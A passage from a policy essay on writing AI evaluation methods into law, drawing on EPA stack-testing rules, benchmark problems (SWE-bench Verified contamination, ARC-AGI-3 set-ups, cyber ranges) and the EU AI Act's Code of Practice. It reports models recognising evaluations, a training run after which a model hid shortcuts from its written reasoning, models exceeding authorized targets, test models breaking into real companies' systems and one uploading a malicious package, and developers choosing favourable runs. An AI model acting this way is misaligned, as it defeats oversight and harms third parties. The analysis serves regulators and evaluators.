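An official stack test may take place only once every few years, and the plant knows when it is coming. Companies had argued in enforcement cases that only this test could prove a violation. In 1997 the EPA changed its rules to let the government and private plaintiffs use any credible evidence about whether a plant would have failed the official test. This could include readings from a continuous monitor or records of a broken dust filter. Companies must also take this evidence into account when they certify that they comply.

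Industry groups objected that this tightened the limits without the EPA saying so. A limit based on a few short tests of well-run plants may be hard to meet every hour of the year. The EPA answered that the official test still defined a violation, and that other evidence only helped show what that test would have found. A federal appeals court dismissed the industry's challenge in 1998 because it came too early, without deciding who was right.

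The EPA's answer works best when the other evidence measures the same thing as the official test. If a plant's monitor records how dark the smoke is rather than pounds of dust, someone has to establish how the two are related at that plant. The rule still makes a fixed test harder to game, because a plant that cleans up only on test day leaves evidence on other days. An AI law could likewise name an official evaluation while letting regulators rely on incident records or outside researchers' results.

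### Equivalence without a trusted reference

Side-by-side testing is in one way easier for AI than for air, since evaluators can run two methods on identical copies of a model. Choosing a reference to compare them with is harder. The particle filter is partly a convention, since Part 53 defines PM2.5 by the methods that measure it. But researchers have spent decades linking particle measurements to illness and death, so a filter reading is useful evidence about harm. AI evaluators have no comparable data linking results on their practice networks to real harm.

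A new AI test may give different results from the old one because it is better. Suppose the reference method gives models basic tools, and three models solve 10%, 20% and 30% of the tasks. A new method with better software raises those scores to 20%, 40% and 60%. The slope of the new scores against the old is 2, so the new method would fail Part 53's criteria even more clearly than Instrument B. Dividing its scores by two would restore agreement but hide the finding that the models can do more than earlier tests had measured.

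High correlation between two tests can also mislead. More capable models tend to do better at almost everything, so across ten models, scores on a general programming test might closely track scores on a network-attack test. A regulator who approved the programming test as a cheaper substitute would miss a model that someone had trained specifically to attack networks. Frontier models also soon become more capable than the models used to compare the methods. Two tests that give similar results for this year's models may both give next year's models full marks, even if one is far more dangerous than another.

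Equivalence would work better for parts of an evaluation. A regulator could compare an automatic grader with human experts on the same answers, or a shorter list of tasks with the full list. For chimney tests, the EPA also has a procedure in which the tester adds a known amount of a pollutant to the sample and checks how much of it the method detects. AI researchers can do something similar by training a model to hide a known skill and checking whether an evaluation reveals it. This doesn't require a trusted reference method, although a skill that researchers planted may be easier to find than one a model acquired in ordinary training.

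A law could also accept any substitute that finds at least as much as the reference method does. Evaluators could then adopt better tools without waiting for a new rule. But by the reasoning in *Portland Cement*, each improvement would make a fixed threshold stricter, so someone would still have to decide whether to move it.

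## How AI tests have held up since 2025

The EPA can keep a filter as its reference method for fine particles because a filter that works this year will work next year. AI tests become outdated much faster. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Two of the best known are SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and ARC-AGI-3, which tests how a model handles unfamiliar puzzles. Both would have caused problems for a law that named them.

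In January 2025, a legislature could have ordered a safety review for any model scoring above 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. This would have seemed sensible because programming skill helps with attacking computers and speeding up AI research, and most of the industry already reported the score.

### A coding test that rejected correct answers

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the request and the code from before a human programmer resolved it, and has to write the change. Automated tests that the model doesn't see then grade the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass on the new, while others check that the change didn't break anything else.

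Many tasks in the original 2023 SWE-bench were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned the test eighteen months later. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

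In 49 of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests look for a function called get_annotation. The request doesn't mention that name, so a programmer who solves the problem but calls the function something else fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that the request didn't mention. For example, one request describes a single bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

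The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full set. If none of them could be solved without knowing what the faulty tests checked for, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, below the 85% in the imaginary law.

The training data of some models included at least some of the test's tasks or answers. This problem, called contamination, is hard to avoid when a test uses public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce parts of the original text or the human fix. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the request and the fix, down to the line numbers. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting the task didn't mention, called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that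 a later version of the software had introduced it.

Scores kept rising after the audit. *SWE-bench Verified*, an archived results page from the testing company Vals AI, lists Claude Opus 5 first on September 1, 2026, with 97.0%. It failed about 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged flawed. Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, but newer models may also be better at guessing what a vague request means, and the reviewers may have been too harsh. The score isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. The imaginary law would have required a review of Opus 5, perhaps rightly, but it might not have covered an equally capable model whose developer had kept the test out of its training data.

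AI-written code can also pass the tests without being good enough for a project to accept. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the independent AI evaluator METR had four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects review AI-written changes that had passed. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes. The three projects supply only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so the exact rejection rate may not apply to the rest.

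A statute that named only "SWE-benchVerified" would have left much of the method open. The research group Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified*, its account of how it runs the benchmark, that it uses 484 of the tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI also deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the human fix. In February 2026 it upgraded the tools, the software environment and the limits on how much a model may read and write, and scores on the same tasks rose significantly. Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, but by September 2026 it had labeled the whole benchmark "Flawed".

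### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, designed its latest benchmark to resist contamination. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games played on a grid of colored cells. Players aren't told the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden.

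The score depends on how many moves the player needs to finish each level:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

The score for each level is based on the human number of moves divided by the model's, squared. The human number is roughly the median among people who finished the level, and the ratio can't exceed 1.15 before squaring. A model that completes every level in twice as many moves as the human number scores 25%. It would score 50% without the squaring, so the choice of formula can double a result.

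The best frontier model scored 0.5% in March 2026. The rest of the year went like this, with results on the hidden games:

| Month | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
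| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The May and July figures come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and OpenAI. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's news report *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from a results table where ARC Prize doesn't name the set-up, though the table's figures for the other models match their adapted scores.

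The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also cut off the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material, as it does in its own products. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

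ARC Prize answered that a common set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September it decided to publish scores from both the standard set-up and one adapted to the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the standard scores to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted scores to show how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The choice of set-up affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted set-up with reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% on the standard one with it set to the maximum.

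A law passed in March that required a review of any model scoring above 75% on ARC-AGI-3 would have applied to Claude Fable 5.2 in November on either test set-up, but to GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only on the adapted one. The ranking also changes, with Fable 5.2 leading on the standard set-up and GPT-6.2 Astra on the adapted one. The drafters could have specified the set-up, but in March they would almost certainly have chosen the standard one, months before anyone showed how much it lowered some models' scores.

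For a safety law, the higher score is usually more relevant, because someone who wants to misuse a model will switch its memory on. But an elaborate set-up can also mislead. The foundation hired researchers to build software around three of the public games, then tested that software on other games. With one team's software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one unfamiliar game and stayed at 0% on another. In such a case, much of the skill comes from the people who wrote the software.

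### Practice networks that stopped being hard

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models by letting them attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1, the institute reported results on its hardest network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). This network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over, but both Astra models did so unaided in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

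If Parliament had written the small network into a statute in April, developers would still have had to use it for testing in December. A pass would still have been informative, but it would no longer have distinguished a model that can exploit a weak network from one that does original security research to break a strong one. The institute could switch to the harder network because no law required it to use a particular one.

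The December result also had limits, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error had given the models more starting access than intended. An institute that is free to choose its method can correct the error, run the test again and say what changed. If a statute had prescribed the starting access and attached consequences to the result, the developer would have had a good argument that this test didn't count.

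### Developers who gain from a particular score

A company can train a model for a test without seeing the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can invent tasks that resemble the public ones, solve them, check the answers automatically and learn from its successes, potentially over millions of tasks. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used those benchmarks' number code for colors (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmarks nor the code.

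Companies also choose which results to advertise. The comparison that spread after GPT-6 Astra's launch was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's score came from the adapted set-up and Sol's from the standard one. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that it had repeated the comparison and summarizes a Fortune investigation into OpenAI's launch post. Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found that five figures had changed after publication, not all in Astra's favor. Astra's hallucination rate, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

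Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, thought companies' edits to published scores were less sinister, because scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies say what changed when they revise a published score. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise.

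If scores vary by even a few points between runs, choosing which run to report is worthwhile. If a model's true score is 80% and its runs have a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will average 82.3% and the worst 77.7%.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that wanted high scores. On a legally required test of dangerous abilities, a company would want a low score, so it would be tempted to use the simplest set-up and report the model's worst run. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI had good reason to investigate, and it found two settings that had lowered the score. It would have had no commercial reason to investigate if the low score had let it avoid a safety review.

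A standard could deal with this trick better than a fixed set-up. A law might require that a tested model have at least the memory, tools and computing time that its developer gives paying customers. That clause would have covered both of OpenAI's settings without naming them, and it would also cover similar features introduced later. Requiring developers to disclose every run would make it harder for them to pick a favorable one.

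### Models that recognize a test

AI models can learn to recognize tests through ordinary training, whereas Volkswagen's software was deliberately programmed to do so. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Guessing would give 50%.

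Models also sometimes show signs of recognizing a test when nobody has asked them about it. While working on the task with the edit_only setting, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

A model's ability to recognize a test does little harm when the test is of programming, since the model is trying to succeed anyway, but it is a bigger problem when evaluators want to know how the model behaves unobserved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorized to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The new model may be that much better behaved, but a model that had learned to recognize this kind of test could also score 0%, and the percentage alone can't rule that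 out. Printing such a test in the annex to a statute would make it easier for models to recognize, since the text would soon be in every developer's training data.

Evaluators can look for clues in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but training can make that evidence unreliable. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts to a good grade instead of doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement.

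Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A law could deliberately create the same pressure. If regulators limited how often a model's reasoning may mention misconduct, a developer could comply by training the model not to mention it, and the test would lose much of its value because the law relied on it. In this case, the legislature would need to protect the evidence as well as prescribe the test, for example by requiring developers to disclose whether they trained on the reasoning that evaluators read.

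### Tests that broke into real companies

Sometimes a test procedure needs to be corrected immediately. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

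Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) faults the models as well as the configuration. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

A legislature might well prescribe the instruction that everything is simulated, or the list of attack software, and testers might need to change either of those the day they find a problem. New York's department needed seven months for its rule on hiring audits, which would be far too long if an AI being tested were attacking strangers' computers. A law that fixes a test method therefore needs to give someone the power to suspend the method without notice and approve a temporary replacement.

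### Hidden and rotating tasks

The case for fixed tests is still strong because they let outsiders compare results across companies and years. The best score on ARC Prize's standard set-up rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, and nobody could have measured that rise if every company had written its own puzzles. SWE-bench likewise compares models using one simple set of tools, and also has a leaderboard open to any system.

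A test that no longer challenges the leading models can still be useful for evaluating others. In a forum thread copied on Brian Lovin's website, a co-creator of SWE-bench said that all benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that top scores can't improve further, but that models below the top still have room to grow. On ARC-AGI-3, a DeepSeek model from October 2026 scored 5.8%, and one from the American company Thinking Machines scored 2.6% in November. A regulator could use last year's test to detect when smaller developers reach the level that caused concern at the frontier a year earlier.

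Keeping tasks hidden limits the simplest kind of gaming. The foundation reports top scores only on hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says this policy is meant to reduce contamination and overfitting (fitting a system so closely to known tasks that it does worse on new ones). One entrant in the 2026 competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones. Secrecy alone wasn't enough for the foundation's earlier benchmarks, because the hidden tasks were so similar to the public ones that training on imitation tasks helped. The foundation therefore made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

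Testing a company's model through its online service also sends the tasks to that company's computers. The foundation accepts the risk of exposure for 55 of the hidden games and guards the other 55 more tightly. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tasks. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks, the tests and the human fixes. Its earlier review, which assigned three engineers to each task, had missed many of the problems the audit found. If a secret test kept a developer from releasing a model, the developer would want to check the test for similar mistakes, much as cement makers wanted the details of the EPA's tests in 1973. One federal proposal would go further and classify the benchmark. A less drastic law could let independent reviewers inspect the tasks but require them to keep what they see confidential.

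Rotation replaces tasks before they wear out, but it can make scores hard to compare from one year to the next. The usual remedy is to keep some tasks in common. Say a regulator has forty tasks and replaces twenty of them each year:

| | 20 retired tasks | 20 shared tasks | 20 new tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 8 solved | 12 solved | | 20 of 40 |
| This year's model | | 16 solved | 6 solved | 22 of 40 |

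The new model solved a third more shared tasks than the old one, although their totals were similar, so the new tasks are probably harder than the retired ones. That inference fails if the shared tasks leaked in the meantime. The regulator could check by running last year's model on the new tasks.

A yearly rotation might be too slow. ARC-AGI-1 lasted from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and by December 2026 four competition teams had passed the 85% mark for its grand prize, as Faisal reports. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from under 1% to 99.9% in about six months, and the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027. New versions are also expensive. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a game studio and paid about 500 people to play, at $115 per 90-minute session plus $5 per completed game. A legislature that orders rotation would have to keep funding such work,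 and the testers would need permission to replace a test as soon as models beat it.

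## The EU AI Act: a duty to use state-of-the-art protocols

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The Act names no benchmark that could become outdated, and the article does not specify tasks, a number of attempts or a maximum error, so other documents have to supply these details.

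### From the Act to the technical documents

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows how those documents fit together:

| Document | Who writes it | What a company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts chosen by the European Commission | A recognized way to demonstrate compliance |
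| Harmonized standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | A presumption of conformity |
| Common specification | The Commission, if the standards bodies refuse or miss their deadline | A presumption of conformity |

A harmonized standard can prescribe methods as well as the requirements they must meet. If a company follows one, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must presume that the company has met its duty to the extent that the standard covers it. The Code of Practice gives companies less assurance because, under its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

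A company can also depart from a common specification if it justifies its own solution as at least equivalent. American air-quality law has a similar rule for substitute instruments, but the EPA compares their readings with those from a reference method and applies numerical limits. The AI Act provides no way to measure whether two evaluations are equivalent.

### What the Code counts as adequate testing

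The European Commission published the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on July 10, 2025. Companies that sign it promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". An appendix, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, explains what that involves.

Each evaluation must be rigorous in three respects. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test as it was run. Evaluators can support this with large samples, repeated runs and proof that the tasks weren't in the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to the model's behavior outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get the same result from the same data, code and conditions. The Code sets no numerical thresholds for any of these, so one company could run each task ten times and another 59 times, and both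 could claim internal validity.

The Code is more specific about elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities. Evaluators must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the tools it will have in expected use. The tool requirement would have covered OpenAI's two memory settings on ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators must also minimize the risk that the model underperforms on purpose.

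Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are testing for. The Code suggests a PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of an established evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. The company must give the team enough computing power, access where appropriate to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower scores. It must also give the team enough time, for example at least 20 business days, which the Code says suits most cases.

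Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. If a company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none, it may go ahead without them but must treat their absence as added uncertainty.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, a report on its tasks, scoring and elicitation. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples can easily miss cheating. If a model cheats in 10% of its runs, the chance that five samples include an example is 41%, and if it cheats in 1% of them, the chance is 5%.

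The company also sets its own safety threshold. It must define measurable capability levels for each major danger, including at least one its model hasn't reached, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) objects that developers answer to nobody for deciding what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers disclose these choices without dictating them. Her objection somewhat understates the Code, which already makes signatories justify their risk criteria to the AI Office. But outsiders can't use those private justifications to compare companies' choices.

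### An exemption that depends on benchmarks

A company can skip the outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The earlier model must have reached the market before the Code came out or completed the full risk assessment. The company must know the earlier model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the two models that would materially raise the risk. Finally, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.

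The benchmark condition is hard to apply. If both models solve 60 of 100 tasks, and each task is an independent trial, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 14 percentage points either way, so the new model could be considerably more capable. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement errors but doesn't specify how wide. A developer that wants the exemption also has a reason to prefer benchmarks on which its new model scores no higher than the old one, although the Code requires the benchmarks to be state of the art.

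### When "standardized" and "state of the art" conflict

A protocol becomes standardized when many evaluators agree to run it the same way. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". Read literally, this definition means that a method stops being the state of the art once everyone has adopted it.

This matters because AI evaluation changes quickly. It would matter little in a slower field, where the best method stays the best for years after evaluators agree on it. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified when it was about as standardized as an AI test gets, and the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3 made models comparable but understated what some of them could do.

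The Code mostly favors state-of-the-art methods. It allows a less advanced one only if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and its preamble says that alternatives with equal or better safety results and greater efficiency deserve consideration for wider use. But the legal duty then depends on a state of the art that nobody has written down. If one laboratory privately develops a better way to expose a model's hidden skills, it is unclear whether its competitors fall behind the state of the art immediately, when the laboratory publishes the method, or when other researchers confirm that it works.

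A harmonized standard could shift the Act toward fixed methods. For example, a standard published in 2028 might prescribe ten attempts at each of forty practice networks. If researchers found a much more sensitive test in 2029, a company using the old procedure would keep its presumption of conformity until someone revised the standard or the Commission overcame or withdrew the presumption. The drafters could reduce this risk by standardizing only what changes slowly, such as how evaluators record runs and report uncertainty, and leaving open the choice of tasks and of the software around the model.

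### How a voluntary code becomes the usual method

Signing the Code is voluntary, but most leading Western developers have signed it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the testing rules, and Meta did not sign any of it.

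A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to satisfy Article 55 and persuade officials who routinely read reports written to the Code. The easiest way is to show that it follows the Code anyway. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The Act itself requires only adequate means of compliance, which need not follow the Code's chapters.

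The Code's influence is also spreading beyond Europe. A model safety framework that METR (2025) wrote for developers takes most of its content from the Code and less from California's law. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that shape expectations worldwide. Multinational developers have little reason to run separate testing programs for the EU and the rest of the world.

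This gives considerable power to a document that no parliament voted on. The experts who led the drafting worked for nine months and took several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and independent researchers. That is more consultation than the US Commerce Department held before it banned noise in census statistics. But developers were commenting on rules for themselves, and they know more about testing frontier models than most of the others who commented.

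A widely used code can also be hard to change once companies have built their procedures around it. The chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting group asked the Commission for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years between reviews would be far too long for a list of benchmarks, but it may be reasonable for rules about rigor, staffing and elicitation.

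### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The Act does specify one measurement and a numerical threshold for it. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so falls under Article 55, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplications). President Biden's 2023 order and California's later law set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

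A common rule of thumb puts the total at:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For three invented models:

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
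| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 12 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

Such a threshold lets a developer work out before training whether the law will apply. The developer doesn't need to run a capability test, and can't get under the limit by training the model to fail one. Counting operations still requires a method, because someone has to decide which operations count as part of training. The Act lets the Commission specify how companies measure and calculate the figures in their technical documentation.

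A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will, and may argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

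The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. It can do so without a new statute, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. But the version of the Act in force since July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. A year earlier, the Code's drafters had warned that it might soon cover too many models. They had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, or giving companies a fast way to contest the presumption.

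Before officials update the threshold, they have to decide which models it is meant to catch, because that determines whether it should rise or fall. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a threshold meant to catch only the frontier has to rise as those models use more computing power. But suppose the threshold is meant to track a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and better techniques halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. The threshold would then have to fall, because a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take a quarter as many in 2026.

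### Regulating companies instead of models

Some critics would drop the model threshold altogether. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They would instead apply frontier rules to companies that meet a test such as high spending on AI research and development. They consider training compute a crude guide to danger, partly because models can now gain a good deal of ability from computing done while they answer a question. Many risks also depend on how a company behaves, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally before release.

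A threshold based on a company's spending is less likely than a compute threshold to become outdated as training techniques improve, and it spares a university that trains one large model. But it would miss a small firm that cheaply trains a capable model on a stronger model's outputs. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations would miss that model too, though the Commission could still designate it. Regulating by company also settles only who must have a testing program, so someone still has to decide which of the company's models to test and how thoroughly. California's law uses both approaches, reserving its heaviest duties for developers that exceed a compute threshold and also have large revenues.

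### The proposal for an evaluation standards taskforce

Eight months before the Code appeared, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues proposed in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) that the EU set up a body of vetted independent researchers to write evaluation standards and keep them current. They feared that rigid standards could hold back a young field and even do harm. The taskforce would work toward internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability.

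Their examples show why a test needs more than one of these qualities. On internal validity, they cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same science benchmark gave noticeably different results. On external validity, they point out that Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests but didn't account for people removing its safeguards, which anyone can do cheaply with a little extra training. Meta's result could be accurate and repeatable and still be a poor measure of the danger of releasing the model.

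Portability means that different organizations can run the same evaluation on their own equipment without rebuilding it. The Code's definition of rigor includes the other three criteria but not portability, although it accepts shared tools as evidence of reproducibility. The omission matters because the Act lets the Commission evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so. If a developer's test runs only on its internal software, officials must either trust the result or spend weeks rebuilding the test. Paskov and colleagues mention existing tools that help, such as Inspect, the UK institute's testing software.

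But portability can conflict with good elicitation. Software that treats every model alike may leave out the memory features that make one of them dangerous, as ARC Prize's standard set-up did. The taskforce paper proposes software that lets evaluators add or remove such features, which would help if developers share the features. Distributing the tasks more widely also makes them more likely to leak into training data.

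The four criteria would make a good framework for a law because they don't depend on any particular benchmark, but they are not yet a standard that an evaluator could pass or fail. A taskforce could fairly easily set a minimum chance of detecting a skill and revise it as tests improved. It would have much more trouble setting a standard for external validity, because it would lack data linking test scores to real harm.

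The paper suggested placing the taskforce within either the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum, where companies, civil society and academics advise the Commission. The Panel seems the better choice for judging methods, because its members are independent experts and the Act already tasks it with helping to develop evaluation tools. The European standards bodies have permanent seats on the Forum, which would help turn the taskforce's work into harmonized standards, but industry also has seats there.

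### Enforcement and amendments by December 2026

Developers have had to comply with Article 55 since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them itself, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

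The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions about Article 55. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission doesn't appear to have published its own evaluation yet. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would let officials see more closely how companies choose their tests.

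The Scientific Panel now has 60 members and first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on matters including model testing. The announcement doesn't mention a taskforce on evaluation standards.

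Staffing may limit how closely the Office can examine companies' methods. Soares reports that the Office has 145 employees, 38 of them on the AI safety team, and that the Commission wants 38 more for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. The Code's drafters had called for 100 on the safety team alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If a law doesn't specify the evaluation method, the officials enforcing it must be able to tell a good evaluation from a weak one. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no such law to enforce, competes for the same experts.

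Work on harmonized standards is behind schedule. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, by 16 months, to December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the official reason was a lack of finished standards and approved assessment bodies. The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place, so developers must meet Article 55 without a harmonized standard.

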